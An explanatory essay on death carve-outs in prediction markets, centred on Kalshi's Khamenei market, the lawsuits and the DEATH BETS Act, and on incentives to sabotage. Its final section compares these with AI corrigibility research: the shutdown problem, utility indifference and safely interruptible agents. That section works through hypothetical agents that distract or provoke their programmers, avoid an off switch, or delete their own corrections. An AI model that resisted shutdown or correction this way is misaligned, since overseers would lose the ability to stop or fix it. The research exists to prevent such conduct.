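Kalshi refunded all trading fees, which O'Boyle puts at around $500,000. It also promised to refund the difference to people who had bought after the death at more than the settlement price. People who had bought earlier would receive the last price before the death. Mansour said the company lost $2.2 million on the market as a result.

An early buyer could still lose money under these terms. Risch had paid 10 cents each for 329 March contracts, so at a settlement price of 2 cents he would lose about $26 on them. That loss would come from the contract's fall to 2 cents while Khamenei was alive, not from the carve-out. A frozen payoff preserves a position's value just before the event, not its purchase price.

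But on March 1, Mansour wrote that Kalshi had covered all net losses and that "No trader lost money on this market." Some traders disputed this and posted records of their losses. A Kalshi employee replied that the money had arrived as separate credits, which users could find in their account activity. Risch and Gliksman still allege that some Yes holders got back less than they had put in.

Covering losses was generous, but doing so as a standing policy would restore the incentive that the freeze removes. Suppose a trader bought contracts at 10 cents each and they are now worth 2 cents. If the leader lives, the contracts will probably become worthless. If the leader dies and the exchange pays only the last price, the trader gets 2 cents a contract and gains nothing from the death. If the exchange also refunds the loss, the trader gets 10 cents, so R − V is 8 cents a contract, or $8,000 on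 100,000 contracts.

Next Event Horizon suggests voiding a market when its subject dies, which has the same weakness. If voiding means returning everyone's stake, it rewards whichever side was losing. Kalshi's refunds were at least discretionary and came after the strikes, so nobody holding contracts beforehand could have counted on them, but traders in the next such market may expect the same treatment.

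### Rule 6.3

On March 2, two days after the strikes, Kalshi filed a "Draft Death Caveat Rulebook Amendment" with the CFTC. It amends Rule 6.3 to cover any contract whose "primary subject" is a person who dies before the contract expires. Until then, the exception for deaths had existed only in the terms of individual contracts, and its wording varied. Kalshi presented the change as a way to clarify and "memorialize" its existing practice, and in its letter to the regulator it cited the need to minimize "perverse incentives".

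The default is still the last traded price before the death. Kalshi's power to go back to an earlier price shows it had learned that the death and the news of it can both be hard to date. The rule also allows the exchange to halt trading if it reasonably believes that the person has died, death is imminent, or the circumstances leading to it may be under way. On February 28 that would have justified a halt within minutes of the first strike. Domer had also asked for an earlier halt, and wanted Kalshi to cancel every trade made between the attack and the pause.

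PredictionDesk notes that decisions under the rule, including those of the Outcome Review Committee, are final. That avoids long disputes over a few cents, but it requires traders to trust the exchange a great deal. Kalshi's parent company also owns Kalshi Trading, a market maker that offers to buy and sell contracts on the platform. The group could therefore gain or lose money depending on a settlement price that its own committee chooses.

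The rule also has a gap, because it protects only the primary subject of a contract, and a death can decide a contract that is formally about something else. The primary subject of a concert contract, for example, is arguably the show rather than the singer. The same problem arises with a contract on whether a government falls or a peace deal survives, if the outcome depends on one person.

### The lawsuits

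Risch and Gliksman sued on March 5 in federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the United States who held a Yes position in the Khamenei market when trading stopped, with separate groups for people who bought before February 28 and people who bought that day. They accuse Kalshi of breach of contract, fraud, negligent misrepresentation and violations of two California consumer-protection laws.

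Their strongest evidence is an email in which Kalshi conceded to customers that many "did not have a full understanding of the rules for this market". They also allege that Kalshi added a prominent warning about the carve-out only after the strikes had begun. Kalshi can answer that the clause was in the published terms, and the low price of the March contract suggests that many traders had found it, but this answer is weaker for someone who read only the summary.

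The plaintiffs also argue that death was the most foreseeable way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office, so the market was effectively a bet on his death, despite the fine print. This is a fair criticism of the market's title and advertising, but it is less persuasive against the payoff, because the freeze gave Yes holders nothing extra for his death.

The plaintiffs want the difference between what they received and the full payout. If a court awarded it, holders would have profited from Khamenei's death, and traders in later markets might expect courts to do the same. That expectation would weaken the freeze, because a carve-out removes the incentive only if traders believe it will hold. The plaintiffs also ask the court to make Kalshi display such terms conspicuously, which would help the freeze.

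A second proposed class action, *Golan v. KalshiEX*, followed in New York on March 24. Truth in Advertising's *CATrends* describes both cases as complaints about inadequate disclosure of the carve-out. It still places the Risch case in California, while DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Litigation Tracker* now places it in the same New York federal court as *Golan*. Both sources list the two cases as pending, though as of November 25, 2026, DeFi Rate had last checked the dockets on August 28.

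### How other exchanges treated the same death

Four platforms had a Khamenei market, and only Kalshi froze the payoff. The table is based on Breen's account of the contracts, except for the Polymarket outcome, which comes from Next Event Horizon.

| Platform | Question | Result after the death | Who gained from the death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kalshi | Out as Supreme Leader before a given date? | Last price before the strikes | Neither side, under the contract terms |
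| PredictIt | Will he vacate the office by May 1? | Yes, paid in full | Yes holders |
| Polymarket (international) | Out as Supreme Leader by February 28? | Yes, paid in full | Yes holders |
| Gemini | Will he remain Supreme Leader through March 31, or a later date? | No, paid in full | No holders |

Gemini's question is whether the leader will remain, which makes it look less like a bet on a death. The incentive is the same, except that the person who gains from a death holds No.

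PredictIt's payout was just as direct, but the site caps the size of each trader's position. It operates under a 2014 letter in which the CFTC's staff agreed not to take action against a small market for academic research. The cap limits how much any one account can make from a death, though it doesn't bring R − V to zero.

Polymarket's contract was trading at about 1 cent the night before the strikes, so anyone who bought then made roughly a hundred times their money. Michigan Public's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026) describes an account that bet on Iran and Khamenei just before the strike that killed him. Critics suspect that people with classified information are making such trades. Trading on secret information is a different problem from causing the event, but full payment rewards both. Under Kalshi's terms, a Yes buyer would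 have gained almost nothing from knowing about the strike in advance.

Polymarket paid in full but also faced a dispute. Its rules required a "consensus of credible reporting" that Khamenei was out, so it had to decide when enough people had reported the death, rather than when the death happened, as Kalshi had to. Traders disputed whether the reports on February 28 had met that standard before the deadline, and holders of a digital token voted on the answer.

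Kalshi and Gemini make the sharpest contrast because the CFTC regulates both. Mansour said US-regulated exchanges may not list a market that settles directly on a death. Gemini listed a market in which death was one of the ways to stop being Supreme Leader, and it paid the No holders in full.

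## Legislators: forbid the stake altogether

Kalshi and Gemini could settle contracts on the same death differently because no US law requires a frozen payoff. The lawmakers who object to betting on deaths want to stop exchanges from listing these contracts at all, rather than require them to freeze the payoff.

Senator Adam Schiff of California, who wrote the main bill, argues that bets on war and death let insiders profit from classified information, encourage violence and bring the public no benefit (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). A freeze addresses part of this argument, but only for one contract, and the trader may have other stakes in the same death.

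### Stakes outside the contract

The leader in the first example has a 10% chance of dying before the deadline and otherwise a 30% chance of leaving office. One exchange charges $0.30 for a Yes contract that freezes on death, and another charges $0.37 for a Yes contract that pays in full on death. A trader buys 10,000 No contracts on the first exchange for $7,000 and 10,000 Yes contracts on the second for $3,700, spending $10,700 in all.

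| What the leader does | Full-payment Yes pays | Frozen No pays | Trader's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves office alive | $10,000 | $0 | −$700 |
| Stays in office | $0 | $10,000 | −$700 |
| Dies | $10,000 | $7,000 | +$6,300 |

The frozen contracts pay $7,000 on a death, their value just before it, so the whole reward for killing the leader comes from the other exchange. But the frozen contracts still help the killer, because they cancel the risk that the leader stays in office. The trader could lose $3,700 with the Yes contracts alone, but holding both reduces the possible loss to $700 and makes the position a pure bet on death.

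This is a good reason not to let frozen and full-payment contracts trade side by side, but a poor reason to ban only the frozen ones. R − V is $7,000 either way, and a ban on only the first exchange would remove the harmless half of the trade.

Shares raise the same problem, and no exchange can freeze their value at the pre-event level. If a leader's death would lift defense shares by 5%, someone who owns $400,000 of them would gain $20,000. A ban on event contracts would not have stopped the man who bombed the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund in 2017, because he had bought options that would gain value if the club's shares fell. A court later sentenced him to 14 years in prison for attempted murder.

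Outside stakes support a ban less than they first appear to. Removing one contract changes the total incentive to cause the event very little if the outside stakes are large, and a ban adds little to a freeze if they are small, because freezing the contract already removes nearly all of the incentive. A ban does the most good where the contract is the biggest stake and the exchange will not freeze it.

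### The law since 2010

The Commodity Exchange Act governs US derivatives, including event contracts, and its Special Rule lets the CFTC block some of those contracts. The rule lists unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, along with any similar activity that the CFTC adds by regulation. Death is not on the list, so a contract on whether an elderly leader will die of an illness falls outside the rule's plain wording. Representative Mike Levin, who sponsors the House version of Schiff's bill, complains of "gaping holes that allow traders to profit off death" in his office's *Rep. Levin & Sen. Schiff Introduce New Bicameral Legislation* (2026).

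Exchanges can list a contract without permission by certifying that it complies with the law, and can open trading the next business day. As written, the CFTC's Rule 40.11 is stricter than the statute. The law firm Cahill (2026) reads it as a flat ban on five kinds of contract, with no need to show that a particular contract harms the public. But according to Mondaq's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets*, the agency does not regard the rule as a blanket prohibition.

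The CFTC has reason to be cautious. In 2023 it blocked Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress, saying they involved gaming and activity that state law forbids. A federal judge overturned the order in 2024, finding that the contracts involved neither, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025.

On June 10, 2026, when the CFTC had only one commissioner, it proposed a narrower version of Rule 40.11 (Sheppard Mullin, *CFTC Proposes Framework for Prediction Markets*). Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2026), the CFTC would have to find that a contract is an event contract, that it involves a listed activity and that it is contrary to the public interest. A contract would involve an activity only if something that happens in that activity determines how the contract settles.

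A "leaves office" contract with a death carve-out would probably pass this test. Mayer Brown's *Sports Speculation and the Public Interest* (2026) explains that the proposal generally leaves political events outside the Special Rule. An assassination would trigger settlement, but an earlier price would set the amount. A contract that pays in full on death is more likely to fail, because the assassination would determine who gets the dollar.

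The CFTC also concedes that, under the proposal, people may trade some harmful contracts before it can ban them. A review can take 90 days, and a leader could easily die in that time. The agency can ask an exchange to suspend trading during the review, but it cannot use the Special Rule to force a suspension.

Opinion was split before the proposal came out. The CFTC had asked for views in March and received about 3,500 comments. Eight senators wanted a categorical ban on contracts about war, terrorism, elections and sports, while the trading firm Susquehanna asked the agency to avoid blanket prohibitions. The comment period on the proposal closed on July 27, and the CFTC appears not to have issued a final rule by late November.

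### The DEATH BETS Act

The U.S. Senate's *DEATH BETS Act* (2026) would replace the agency's discretion with a prohibition. As Schiff introduced it on March 10, the bill would have barred any contract that "involves, relates to, or references an individual's death", or that correlates closely with one. A death carve-out references death, so an exchange that added one to remove the incentive to kill would have made its own contract illegal.

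The version the Senate passed on November 19 is narrower. Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026) describes two banned categories. One covers contracts that expressly reference terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or similar activities that the CFTC may add. The other covers contracts that, when listed, are "reasonably expected to resolve principally based on the death of an individual".

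A frozen contract on most leaders would pass, because nobody expects a contract on a healthy prime minister to resolve mainly through a death. The contract on Khamenei would have been a harder case, since he was in his mid-eighties and a war was approaching. Kalshi could have argued that his death would affect only when holders were paid, not how much, but "resolve" could also mean that the contract ends. An exchange would be wise to write "death" rather than "assassination" in its carve-out, because mentioning assassination could put the contract in the first category.

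| Rule | "Leaves office" contract, paid in full on death | Same contract, frozen on death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current Rule 40.11 | Exchanges have listed it | Exchanges have listed it |
| June 2026 proposal | At some risk | Probably allowed |
| Bill as introduced | Barred if its terms mention death or it tracks one closely | Barred, because the carve-out mentions death |
| Bill as passed | Allowed unless death is the main way it should resolve | Probably allowed, with doubt over old or threatened leaders |

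The passed version is weak because it is based on how likely a death is to settle the contract, while the incentive to kill depends on how much the death pays. If a healthy leader has a 1% chance of dying in office, a full-payment contract priced at about 30 cents would stay legal, and a killer who held it would still gain about 70 cents per contract. Requiring every contract to be frozen when the person it concerns dies would address this better than the ban does.

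The bill may also fail to cover some of the markets its sponsor objects to. On the Senate floor, Schiff complained about a market on whether Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill*, reports that one Polymarket trader made more than $400,000 on Maduro's removal. But a contract on whether a president will leave office does not expressly reference war. The ban also applies only to exchanges and clearinghouses registered with the CFTC, so it would not cover the international platform where Polymarket listed its full-payment contract on Khamenei.

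The Senate passed the bill by voice vote. Its other sponsor, John Curtis of Utah, said a late amendment leaves the law on other event contracts, including those on gaming, unchanged, according to his release in the Standard-Examiner's *Sen. Curtis applauds Senate passage of bills* (2026). LegiList's *DEATH BETS Act* (2026) shows that the House bill has been with the Agriculture Committee since March and still has the original broad wording. CoinLab's *US Senate passes bill banning prediction bets on death and war* (2026) found no House schedule as of November 20. If the House doesn't pass the Senate's version before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

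### The case against a ban

The fear behind these bills goes back at least to 1995, when Jim Bell proposed in *Assassination Politics* that anonymous donors reward whoever correctly "predicted" the date of an official's death. The same fear ended the Policy Analysis Market, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing in 2003 so that traders could forecast political and military developments in the Middle East. On July 28 of that year, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced it as betting on terrorism, citing sample screens on its website, one of which mentioned the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The Pentagon canceled the project the next day.

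Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design it, has defended such markets ever since. His *Foul Play in Information Markets* (2006) examines several ways traders might misbehave, including lying, price manipulation and sabotage. Hanson mainly argues that these markets should be compared with other ways of getting forecasts. Committee members and paid experts also have reasons to lie or to make their own predictions come true. A market open only to the kind of people who would have sat on a committee should have about as much foul play as the committee would.

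That is persuasive for a market inside an agency or company, but much less so for an exchange that anyone can join, because a committee's members are few and known to their employer.

Hanson's side also opposes the ban because outside stakes are already available. Anyone who plans an attack can bet against airline shares or buy oil, in markets far larger than any exchange for event contracts. On this argument, a small new market would add little temptation, and its prices might give warning of the attack. Investigators looked for such trades made before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the 9/11 Commission found that the most suspicious ones, in options on airline shares, had innocent explanations. This suggests that terrorists seldom use financial markets this way, but it also means that unusual trading is a poor warning sign.

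Position limits strengthen the argument. If the most that anyone can win from a death is $1,000, hardly anybody will risk life in prison for it. The limit has to apply to the payout, because a limit on the stake still allows large prizes on unlikely events. A trader who stakes $100 on contracts that cost 2 cents and pay $1 can collect $5,000. Limits also fail if one person can open many accounts, or if the harm is easy to cause, like a hoax threat that cancels a concert. And they hurt the people who want the forecasts, because a trader who can win only $1,000 won't spend much on research.

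Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, also defends the information these markets provide. Grigera Naón reports that in March Coplan called markets on conflicts a "complicated question" but argued that they are useful. Schiff sees no public benefit in them. That disagreement matters less for frozen contracts, which lose most of the information about deaths anyway.

### Betting on the president's words

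Neither side's argument covers a bettor who can decide the outcome without effort or expense. On Kalshi's "mention markets", traders bet on whether a person will say a particular word in public. Suppose a contract on a word trades at 20 cents. A speaker who owns 10,000 Yes contracts would gain $8,000 by saying the word, without having to commit a crime.

CoinLab's *CFTC stays Kalshi contracts on Trump’s words* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the CFTC ordered Kalshi to suspend its contracts on what President Trump will say. The agency's staff had warned exchanges in September about outcomes that one person or a small group may control. On October 1 Kalshi listed a contract on which nicknames Trump would use before 2027, and the CFTC believes Kalshi did not adequately address the warning. Kalshi has until December 11 to show that it did not falsely certify the contracts. The CFTC has not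 found that anyone manipulated them.

Kalshi complied with the order, though its chief executive opposed it, Washenko (2026) reports in *CFTC tells Kalshi to stop letting people bet on Trump's speeches*. The company will keep some mention markets related to the administration, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* (2026).

The Block's *Former White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for Kalshi trades* (2026) describes how Perez read Trump's speeches about an hour before delivery and bet on the words in them. The CFTC also barred him from its registered exchanges for three years. Unlike Perez, former congressman George Santos chose the outcome he bet on. He traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while making public statements about his plans. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative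 Trading* points out that people cannot steal information about their own plans from themselves, which is presumably why the CFTC accused Santos of manipulation and not insider trading.

A freeze doesn't help in a mention market. It works for a "leaves office" contract because a leader can leave in ways other than dying, and the contract can still pay out on those. A mention contract is only about the act that the exchange doesn't want to reward. If the payoff froze whenever the president said the word, traders would have nothing left to bet on. The exchange therefore has to keep out everybody with influence over the speech or drop the contract.

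The same applies to many sports bets. O'Boyle (2026), in *Sports Contracts ‘Based On Actions Of Single Individual’ May Be Manipulation Risk*, reports that the CFTC gave a similar warning about them in March. In 2024 the basketball player Jontay Porter left games early so that bets on his poor statistics would win.

### How much sabotage a position buys

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models employees who trade on how their company's projects will turn out and can then secretly change the result. The paper works out how much manipulation to expect and how it affects prices.

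A stripped-down version shows the logic. An engineer holds x contracts that each pay $1 if a product ships late. Raising the chance of a delay by e costs the engineer ½ce² in effort and risk of discovery, where c measures how hard sabotage is. Small nudges are therefore cheap and large ones expensive. The engineer's net gain is

xe − ½ce²,

which is highest at e = x/c. With 1,000 contracts and c = $20,000, the engineer adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a delay, for an expected gain of $50 at a cost of $25. With a limit of 100 contracts, the best choice is half a percentage point, and the net gain drops from $25 to 25 cents.

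A position limit reduces sabotage only if it reduces the total that people with influence hold. Ten engineers with 100 contracts each would together add the same 5 points. Limits work better against murder, because someone with a small position would still have to take the full risk of committing it.

The formula leaves out the price the engineer paid for the contracts because that money is spent whether or not the project is delayed. Other traders may expect sabotage and charge more for a bet on a delay, but an engineer who has bought one still gains by causing a delay. The market price then reflects the expected sabotage, so managers can't use it to forecast how the project would have gone without the market.

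Employees who bet on an early launch have the opposite incentive. Since every contract has two sides, the two kinds of interference would cancel out if both were equally easy, but delaying a product is usually much easier than speeding it up.

### Scoring rules that never reward harm

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) asked whether an organizer can pay for honest forecasts without ever making it profitable to cause harm. They call a scheme "principal-aligned" if no forecaster can earn more by making the organizer worse off. In their basic model, the organizer's preferences are known, forecasters care only about their payment, and they can take any harmful action before they report.

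Their main theorem identifies every proper scoring rule that passes this test. An honest forecaster's expected score must depend only on the organizer's expected utility, and it must be a convex function of that utility that never decreases. Convexity, meaning that the curve never bends downward, makes honest reporting the best choice under any proper scoring rule. The new requirement is that the function never decreases, which ensures that making things worse can't raise the score.

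Let q be the chance that the product ships on time. Under the squared-error rule, an honest forecaster expects −q(1 − q), which is less than a saboteur's perfect 0. Adding a bonus of 1 point whenever the product ships on time raises the honest forecaster's expected score to q². If q is 0.7, the honest forecaster expects 0.49 and the saboteur still gets 0. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast still gives the best expected score. A smaller bonus would not be enough. With half a point, a forecaster who saw a 30% chance of success would expect −0.06 and would still do better by ruining the launch.

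The first drawback of these rules is lost information. The score depends only on how well things are expected to go for the organizer, so it cannot reward a forecaster for knowing which of two equally bad failures is coming.

The second drawback is expense. Ordinarily an organizer can pay many forecasters cheaply with Hanson's method, which rewards each person only for improving on the previous forecast's score. If a point is worth $100 and the opening forecast is 0.7, the whole group earns at most $49, however many people take part, because each person's score is subtracted from the next person's. But the subtraction also cancels the bonus. To keep everyone honest, the company has to pay the bonus separately to each person who might sabotage the launch. With 100 employees, that costs $10,000 if the product ships on time.

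This is the source of the result that the cost can grow in proportion to the size of the group. Shi and colleagues found a similar overpayment when they limited what forecasters could do and let the organizer's preferences be uncertain.

An organizer who wants to know how likely a leader's assassination is must give forecasters a stake in it, and that stake is safe only if they do better when the leader survives. A company could arrange this for its employees, but a public exchange would have to pay every potential killer to hold back. A frozen contract avoids this expense because it isn't used to forecast the assassination.

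## Utility indifference: compensate the agent for what it expected

A legislature can remove a trader's stake in a death by forbidding the contract, but no similar ban can remove an AI system's stake in its own shutdown, because a system that pursues a goal will usually achieve less of it once it is switched off. The designer can only change the utility the system gets from shutdown.

### The shutdown problem

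Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It has a normal utility function, N, which describes its ordinary work and may contain mistakes. A second function, S, rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine N and S so that the agent

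1. shuts down if someone presses the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent a press,
3. has no incentive to cause a press,
4. builds other machines or programs only if they obey shutdown commands too, and
5. otherwise pursues N.

Soares and colleagues reject penalizing the agent for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button, because the agent would still want to avoid shutdown and would look for ways to influence the programmers that the penalties don't cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to fight the heating coil.

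Another approach is to give the agent a fixed reward, c, for shutting down. Suppose the agent expects 100 units of utility from carrying on, and the chance of the shutdown button being pressed is 20%. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2c. Distracting the programmers would cut the chance of a press to 10% but lower the utility of carrying on to 95, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1c. The agent does better by distracting them whenever c is below 55. If provoking the programmers would raise the chance of a press to 30% and also lower the utility of carrying on to 95, the agent would do better by provoking them whenever c was above 135.

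Soares and colleagues' first two theorems generalize this. The agent will accept a cost to make a press less likely if c is low enough (Theorem 1), or to make one more likely if c is high enough (Theorem 2). Too high a reward may be the more dangerous mistake, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get someone else to press it.

Any c between 55 and 135 is safe against these two actions, but the safe range shrinks when manipulation takes less effort. If distracting or provoking the programmers uses up 1 unit of utility instead of 5, the range is only 91 to 107. The range also shifts when the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery and now expects 200 units from carrying on, giving up 5 units to distract the programmers is worthwhile for any c below 155. A reward of 100, which was ideal before the win, is now far too low, so the reward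 has to change with the agent's expectations.

### Armstrong's construction

Armstrong's 2010 paper begins with a person whose finger is on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI would take control of the detonator first. But if it valued being blown up as highly as a successful betrayal, it would leave the detonator alone, because a plan that ignores the detonator is simpler and less likely to fail. The person would then have a chance to stop it.

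To bring this about, Armstrong connects the explosives to an event X. The method considers every possible world, meaning every complete course that history could take, and groups together the worlds that have the same history up to X. Each group E has two parts: E1, the worlds in which X happens, and E0, the worlds in which it doesn't. U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of the two parts, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. The agent keeps its old utility function u except in worlds where X happens. There its utility becomes

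v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

Suppose that in one group of worlds the agent has just finished building a factory, and expects 100 units if the explosives don't go off. If they do go off, the factory is equally likely to survive, which is worth 10, or collapse, which is worth −10. U(E1) is therefore 0, and the agent gets an extra 100 units whether the factory survives or collapses. Survival is now worth 110 and collapse 90, so the agent still prefers survival, but the average is 100, the same as without an explosion. In another group, where the factory is only half built, U(E0) might be 40, and the extra amount would be 40. The extra amount depends on how well things were going just before X, much as Kalshi's settlement depends on the last price before a death.

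Subtracting U(E1) from every world in E1 brings their average to zero, and adding U(E0) brings it up to U(E0). As with any frozen payoff, the group's expected utility then doesn't depend on the probability of X. The worlds in a group look identical to the agent until X, so nothing it learns beforehand can make the averages of E0 and E1 differ. The probability of X therefore doesn't affect the agent's decisions before X.

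Armstrong also showed that the grouping can start out coarse. If the agent can't yet distinguish two histories, it can treat them as one group and split them later, and the averages still balance. People can use this to check the method, because even a crude version of the AI's utility function should give the same average on both sides.

Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, so that its probability would stay constant and the agent couldn't work out in advance that X is certain. If the agent did work this out, U(E0) would be an average over worlds with zero probability, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. A programmer's decision to press a button is a poor choice for X because a clever agent may be able to influence or predict it.

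### The compensation term

Soares and colleagues adapted the method to a button that people press. If nobody presses it, the agent's utility is N. If somebody does, its utility is S + f(a), where a is the agent's first action and f is the compensation term:

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

E is the agent's expected value, given the conditions after the bar. The first part gives the agent what it would have expected without a press, which removes the reason to prevent one. The second part subtracts what the agent expects to get from shutting down, which removes the reason to cause a press.

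Because f depends only on the first action, it is a constant by the time of the press and can't affect the agent's remaining choices. The definition is therefore not circular, even though the value of a shutdown depends on what the agent does after the press, which depends on its utility, which includes f.

Here is the earlier example again, with a proper shutdown worth 10 units under S:

| First action | Chance of a press | Utility without a press | Compensation | Utility after a press | Expected utility |
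| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work normally | 20% | 100 | 90 | 10 + 90 = 100 | 100 |
| Distract the programmers | 10% | 95 | 85 | 10 + 85 = 95 | 95 |
| Provoke the programmers | 30% | 95 | 85 | 10 + 85 = 95 | 95 |

In each row the agent gets the same utility with or without a press, so the chance of a press doesn't affect the expected utility. Even a distraction that ruled out a press would be worth only 95.

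Soares and colleagues proved three things about this agent. Once somebody presses the button, it acts only on S, so it shuts down (Theorem 3). When choosing its first action, before any press, it always prefers the one with the higher expected N given no press, so it won't give up any N to change the odds of a press (Theorem 4). It follows that until the press the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues N and believes nobody will ever press the button (Theorem 5).

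*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explainer, illustrates Theorem 5 with a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. The attendant promises to top up the blue box until it matches the red one. The player should put all $100 in the red box, and then has no reason to care how the coin lands. But the player also has no reason to put anything in the blue box, and an agent with the compensation term likewise has no reason to devote any resources to making a shutdown go well. Soares and colleagues saw this as a serious flaw. They also found that the agent can gain by arranging for the shutdown button to be pressed after bad luck, and they concluded that the shutdown problem was still open.

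The compensation has to match what the agent expects if nobody presses the button, which may differ from what it expects once a press is close. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent whatever it expects once it has reached the point where a person may shut it down. Suppose an agent expects 100 units if it avoids that point and only 60 once it gets there. With compensation of 60, it still does 40 units better by avoiding that point, so it has an incentive to avoid the button.

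Indifference also leaves all the monitoring to people. Nalisnick points out in the lecture slides *The Off-Switch Problem* that somebody has to inspect the agent's first action and be ready to press the button. The agent won't hide a mistake to avoid a press, but it has no reason to report one either.

### Agents that learn from interruptions

The agents above can calculate their prospects from the start. Many real systems learn by reinforcement instead, trying actions and repeating the ones that bring rewards. Such a system can learn to avoid its off switch from experience alone.

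Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The designers chose the right rewards, but the robot treats the interruptions as part of the task.

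Orseau and Armstrong first make the interruption part of the robot instead of part of its surroundings. When somebody presses the button, the robot temporarily switches to a different set of rules, such as "go back inside", as if it had decided to do so itself. They call a learning agent safely interruptible if it still ends up choosing the actions that would be best without any further interruptions.

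Some learning algorithms already have this property. Q-learning keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it has just taken toward

reward + discount × value of the best next action.

Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes. Suppose that once the robot is outside, carrying in a box is worth 1 and coming back empty-handed is worth 0, and that interruptions force it to come back empty-handed half the time. Without discounting, Q-learning values going outside at 1, because carrying in a box is the best next action, however often interruptions prevent it. That is more than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa averages over the actions the robot actually takes, so it values going outside at 0.5 and the robot stays indoors.

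Sarsa needs only a small change, which is to update its estimate after an interruption with an action drawn from its normal rules instead of the action the interruption forced on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that this is equivalent, apart from a scaling factor, to compensating the agent with the value of the action it would have chosen minus the value of the forced one. The modified Sarsa therefore has a frozen payoff. Q-learning needs no compensation because the forced action never enters its estimate.

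Even a Q-learning agent must carry in some boxes to learn what they are worth, and it might never do so if every interruption succeeded. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let each press take effect only with some probability, which starts below 1 and rises toward 1 as the agent learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the same method for groups of agents that people can interrupt individually.

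This makes the button unreliable early on. On one schedule that meets the conditions of the proof, a press fails with probability 1/ln t after t steps, which is still 7% after a million steps. Holding the button down helps because the agent makes a fresh draw at each step, and two failures in a row would then have only about a 0.5% chance.

The guarantee is also asymptotic. It describes how the agent behaves after unlimited learning and doesn't limit what it does while still learning. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the proof assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other and tries every action in every situation infinitely often. The case people worry about most, a robot that can permanently wreck its own off switch, breaks this assumption.

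Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an idealized agent that can learn any predictable environment a computer could simulate. This result doesn't assume that mistakes are reversible, but it compares the agent with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up, so an early disaster doesn't count against it.

They left three questions open. The first is whether the approach works for policy-search methods, which adjust behavior directly instead of estimating the value of each action. These include the policy-gradient methods that developers commonly use to train language models. The second is whether the chance that a press takes effect can rise toward 1 faster while the agent still reliably learns the best behavior. The third is how to handle scheduled interruptions. If the operator turns a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, the robot shouldn't start a delicate job at 1:55,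 but an agent that learns to ignore interruptions has no reason to wait.

### Switching from one goal to another

Programmers who find a mistake in an AI's goals may want to correct it and leave the system running. An agent that expects the change has an incentive to prepare for it, perhaps by neglecting its current task in favor of the next one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "seamless transition" removes this incentive with a one-time compensatory reward.

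Suppose the agent should pursue goal A until a certain time and goal B afterwards. At the switch it receives a corrective reward:

the most it could expect to earn under A − what it expects to earn under B.

Before the switch, the agent expects its reward under B plus the corrective reward. The two B terms cancel, leaving the most it could get under A, so it pursues A as well as it can. After the switch, the agent can no longer change the corrective reward, so it pursues B. This is Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 17.

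They apply it to the concert robot that hands out wristbands and later serves drinks. Suppose a young-looking guest has a two-thirds chance of being under 18. Because humans occasionally check the robot's decisions, it loses 2/300 of a point on average if it gives this guest a wristband and 1/300 if it refuses. Without a correction, the robot gives out the wristband anyway, because doing so lets it earn a whole point at the bar. The corrective reward cancels that point, so the robot turns the guest down. At the bar, it still serves everyone with a wristband.

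Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the agent would lose nothing by deleting the correction, so the agent has no reason to keep it. They suggest subtracting very slightly less than the full B term, which should make the correction more stable without changing the agent's behavior.

### A method that works on goals nobody understands

The best argument for utility indifference is that the designer doesn't have to understand the utility function. Armstrong observes that if people knew how much an AI valued betrayal, they would set that value to zero or below. Indifference is for cases where they can't find out. The designer specifies an event and adds the difference between two of the agent's expectations to its utility function, which is possible even when the function is far too complicated for anyone to read.

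Armstrong and O'Rourke add that indifference should last even if the agent becomes much more capable than the people in charge of it. A lock or a guard becomes less effective as the agent gets smarter. An indifferent agent may well be able to disable its button, but it gains nothing from that.

The agent also can't disagree with the reference value the way a trader can disagree with a market price, because the compensation is calculated from the agent's own probabilities.

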